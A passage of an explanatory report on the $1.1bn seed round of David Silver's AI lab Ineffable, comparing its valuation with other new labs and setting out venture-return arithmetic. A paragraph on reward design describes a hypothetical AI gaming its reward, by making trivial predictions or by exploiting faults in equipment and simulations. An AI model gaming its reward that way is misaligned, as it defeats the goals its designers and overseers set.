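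Ineffable's seed round is a record only for Europe. Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's American laboratory, raised a $2bn seed round in June 2025, according to Oreskovic. In December 2026 another American company, Discovery Loop, announced a $1.2bn seed round.

### What investors paid for similar laboratories

Kahn counts Ineffable among the "neolabs", frontier AI companies started in the past two years, many of them led by veterans of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. His other examples include Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Recursive Superintelligence.

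Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, is the closest precedent for Ineffable's price. Peers reported in *What SSI’s $5 Billion Valuation Really Means* that the company raised $1bn at a $5bn valuation in September 2024, when it was three months old and had ten staff and no product. Thinking Machines raised $2bn at a reported $10bn valuation, according to The Economist's *Tech giants, investor spending on AI verging on unhinged* (2025).

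Two more large rounds followed in the autumn of 2026. Flapping Airplanes, which is about the same age as Ineffable and wants to train AI with less data and computing power, raised $1bn at a $6bn valuation in October (Stanciuc, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, 2026). Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August to build AI for science and engineering. Dean's *Our Seed Round* (2026) called Discovery Loop's $1.2bn round "oversubscribed", meaning investors offered more than the company wanted to take. The company didn't disclose a valuation, according to HedgeCo's *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026).

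Where it is unclear whether the valuation includes the new money, the table lists two values for the stake sold, the first if it doesn't and the second if it does.

| Laboratory | Date | Amount | Valuation | Pre- or post-money | Stake sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1bn | $5bn | Unclear | 17% or 20% |
| Thinking Machines | June 2025 | $2bn | $10bn | Unclear | 17% or 20% |
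| AMI | March 2026 | $1.03bn | $3.5bn | Pre-money | 23% |
| Ineffable | April 2026 | $1.1bn | $5.1bn | Post-money | 22% |
| Flapping Airplanes (a later round) | October 2026 | $1bn | $6bn | Unclear | 14% or 17% |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2bn | Undisclosed | | Unknown |

Whether a valuation includes the new money matters most in the comparison with AMI. Before the new money, Ineffable was valued at $4bn and AMI at $3.5bn, a difference of 14%. Comparing Ineffable's $5.1bn, which includes the new money, with AMI's $3.5bn, which doesn't, would put the difference at 46%.

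The Next Web wrote that Silver "commands a premium" because of his record. His company was valued slightly higher than that of LeCun, who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, but at only about half as much as Murati's was ten months earlier. If Safe Superintelligence's $5bn valuation was post-money, its terms matched those the Financial Times reported for Ineffable in February, $1bn raised at a pre-money valuation of $4bn. Sequoia also invested in Safe Superintelligence's round, so it had already paid this kind of price for a famous researcher without a product.

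That earlier investment had also done very well on paper. The Next Web reported that Safe Superintelligence had reached a valuation of $32bn by April 2025, still without a product. Sequoia's partners would have known this when they flew to London to meet Silver.

The stakes in the table vary much less than the valuations, which may help to explain the $4bn pre-money valuation that the lead investors never justified in public. If a laboratory needs about $1bn for computing and its founder is willing to sell about a fifth of it, the round has to value it at about $5bn, including the new money. To raise $1.1bn, Silver and the other existing shareholders would have given up 35% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $2bn, compared with 12% at $8bn, and the larger sale would have left much less for future staff and later investors. The investors could still have refused the price, so this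 reasoning suggests how the two sides might have arrived at $4bn but doesn't show that the company was worth that much.

These prices also aren't independent of each other, because several investors backed more than one of the laboratories. Nvidia invested in both AMI and Ineffable. Index, which joined Ineffable's round, co-led the one for Flapping Airplanes. Lightspeed, Google's parent company Alphabet, and LeCun all invested in Discovery Loop. Dina reported that Lightspeed and Index were also in talks to back Emulate. Ineffable's price was ordinary by these investors' standards, but the comparison can't show whether they are paying too much for new laboratories in general.

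Later prices suggest that investors' enthusiasm lasted at least until the autumn. Flapping Airplanes' $6bn valuation was four times its January valuation, although its earlier shareholders gained less than that. If both valuations were post-money, the $6bn included $1bn of new cash and the share price rose about 3.3 times. Ineffable doesn't appear to have raised money since April, so no later sale has tested its own price.

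### What a $5.1bn price requires

Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail, so they judge a price by the average return across all possible outcomes. A hypothetical example shows what Ineffable would have to become to justify a price of $5.1bn.

Suppose an investor pays $51m for 1% of the company and wants an expected return of three times the money, or $153m. This is a reasonable target, since tripling money over ten years is a return of about 12% a year. Suppose also that later rounds dilute the stake to 0.5%. Three rounds that each sold 20% of the company would do this, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51. Finally, suppose Ineffable has a 5% chance of success and the shares are otherwise worthless.

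To average $153m, the investor needs $153m ÷ 0.05, or $3.06bn, in the one case in 20 that succeeds. For a 0.5% stake to be worth $3.06bn, the whole company must be worth $612bn. In general:

- value needed on success = (target multiple × post-money valuation) ÷ (chance of success × share of the stake kept)

| Chance of success | Value needed if investors keep half their stake | Value needed if they keep 80% |
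|---|---|---|
| 5% | $612bn | $383bn |
| 10% | $306bn | $191bn |
| 20% | $153bn | $96bn |

Doubling the chance of success halves the value needed. Dilution also matters a good deal, because Ineffable will probably need several more rounds to pay for the computing it plans to buy.

If Ineffable reached Safe Superintelligence's $32bn valuation after the same dilution, its April investors would have about 3.1 times their money. To expect a threefold return, they would therefore need to be almost certain of that outcome. If the outcome were instead the $1tn that GeekWire gave for Anthropic on secondary markets, they would need about a 3% chance of reaching it, six times the chance needed to break even without dilution.

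The example assumes that investors lose everything if the company fails, which may be too harsh. If they hold preference shares and the company closes or is sold before it has spent all its cash, they could get some of their money back. If they recovered half of it on average in the failures, the value needed at a 5% chance of success would fall from $612bn to about $515bn. The reduction would be smaller if the company had less cash left.

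Frank Chang of Flying Fish argues that success would justify a price above $5bn. His argument is an informal version of this calculation, but it leaves out the chance of success. An investor who puts that chance at 20% needs the company to reach a value of $153bn, which several AI companies have passed, while one who puts it at 1% needs about $3tn.

### Whether the research can work outside games

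The main doubt about Silver's plan concerns the reward. In Go, the reward is the result of the game, but nobody has written a comparable rule for scoring general intelligence. The Next Web points out that reinforcement learning has done much worse in open-ended settings where it is unclear what should count as success.

A substitute score can make things worse. Suppose the designers of a superlearner want it to do science and reward it for each prediction that an experiment confirms. It could collect unlimited reward by predicting that dropped objects will fall. If the designers reward surprising predictions instead, it might look for faults in the measuring equipment. The Next Web calls this kind of failure a central unsolved problem in AI safety, since a very capable system pursuing the wrong goal could do real damage.

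Silver's answer is to put agents in simulations where they can pursue goals, learn from experience and work together, according to a Wired profile cited by GeekWire. This deals with part of the problem, because a simulation can provide almost unlimited attempts and automatically score a simple goal such as moving a block to a shelf. But someone still has to choose goals that lead from moving blocks to discovering physics, and agents often find and exploit errors in a simulation. The Decoder describes a related idea, world models, which an agent uses to predict the consequences of its actions before taking them. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, thinks world models could be very important but sees cost and technical difficulty as the biggest obstacles.

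Chang's defence is mostly an argument against language models. He told GeekWire that "many prominent AI researchers" share his doubts about them, and he is right that Silver is not alone. LeCun and Sutskever have founded laboratories to look beyond today's language models, and Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, has done the same with Core Automation.

These researchers agree far more about the problem than about the solution, though. LeCun is working on world models with lasting memory, while Tworek wants models that keep learning after their initial training. Neither aim requires giving up human data altogether, which Silver intends to do. Doubts about language models are a reason to consider all of these companies, but not to choose Ineffable in particular. Those doubts could also be wrong, and the argument for Ineffable gets weaker each time a language model does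 something critics thought impossible.

Chang's argument about people has held up better so far. He predicted in April that Silver would "attract the very best talent", and the September recruits included the four from DeepMind and Alexandre Laterre, former head of research at the London AI company InstaDeep. Good recruits make it more likely that Ineffable will find out whether the idea works, but they can't make it work if it is wrong.

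### Warnings about seed prices

The Economist complained in June 2025 that investors were "vibe valuing" AI start-ups, giving them huge valuations with little regard for ordinary financial measures. Its main example was Thinking Machines, which had no revenue and not much of a strategy when it raised $2bn. Ineffable had no revenue either, but it did have an unusually definite research plan. The Economist made one exception, for the possibility that superintelligence was close. Chang would presumably agree that the price depends on that possibility, so the two differ mainly over how likely it is.

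Hassabis gave a similar warning in a podcast interview in December 2025. He said that parts of the AI industry were probably in a bubble, citing "seed rounds for startups that basically haven't even got going yet". He doubted that their prices were sustainable, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thinks startups are in the midst of an 'AI bubble'*.

He wasn't talking about Ineffable, which hadn't yet announced any plans to raise money. He was describing valuations of "tens of billions of dollars", several times the valuation Silver's investors later accepted. He also runs a laboratory that loses researchers to such start-ups, so he has some reason to want investors to stop funding them. His general point still applies to Ineffable, whose investors put in $1.1bn before it had published any results of its own.

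When Silver left, Hassabis publicly wished him well and said this was "how thriving ecosystems are built". Google then bought shares in Ineffable at the April price. It also had business reasons for investing, so the purchase doesn't show that it thought the price was right.
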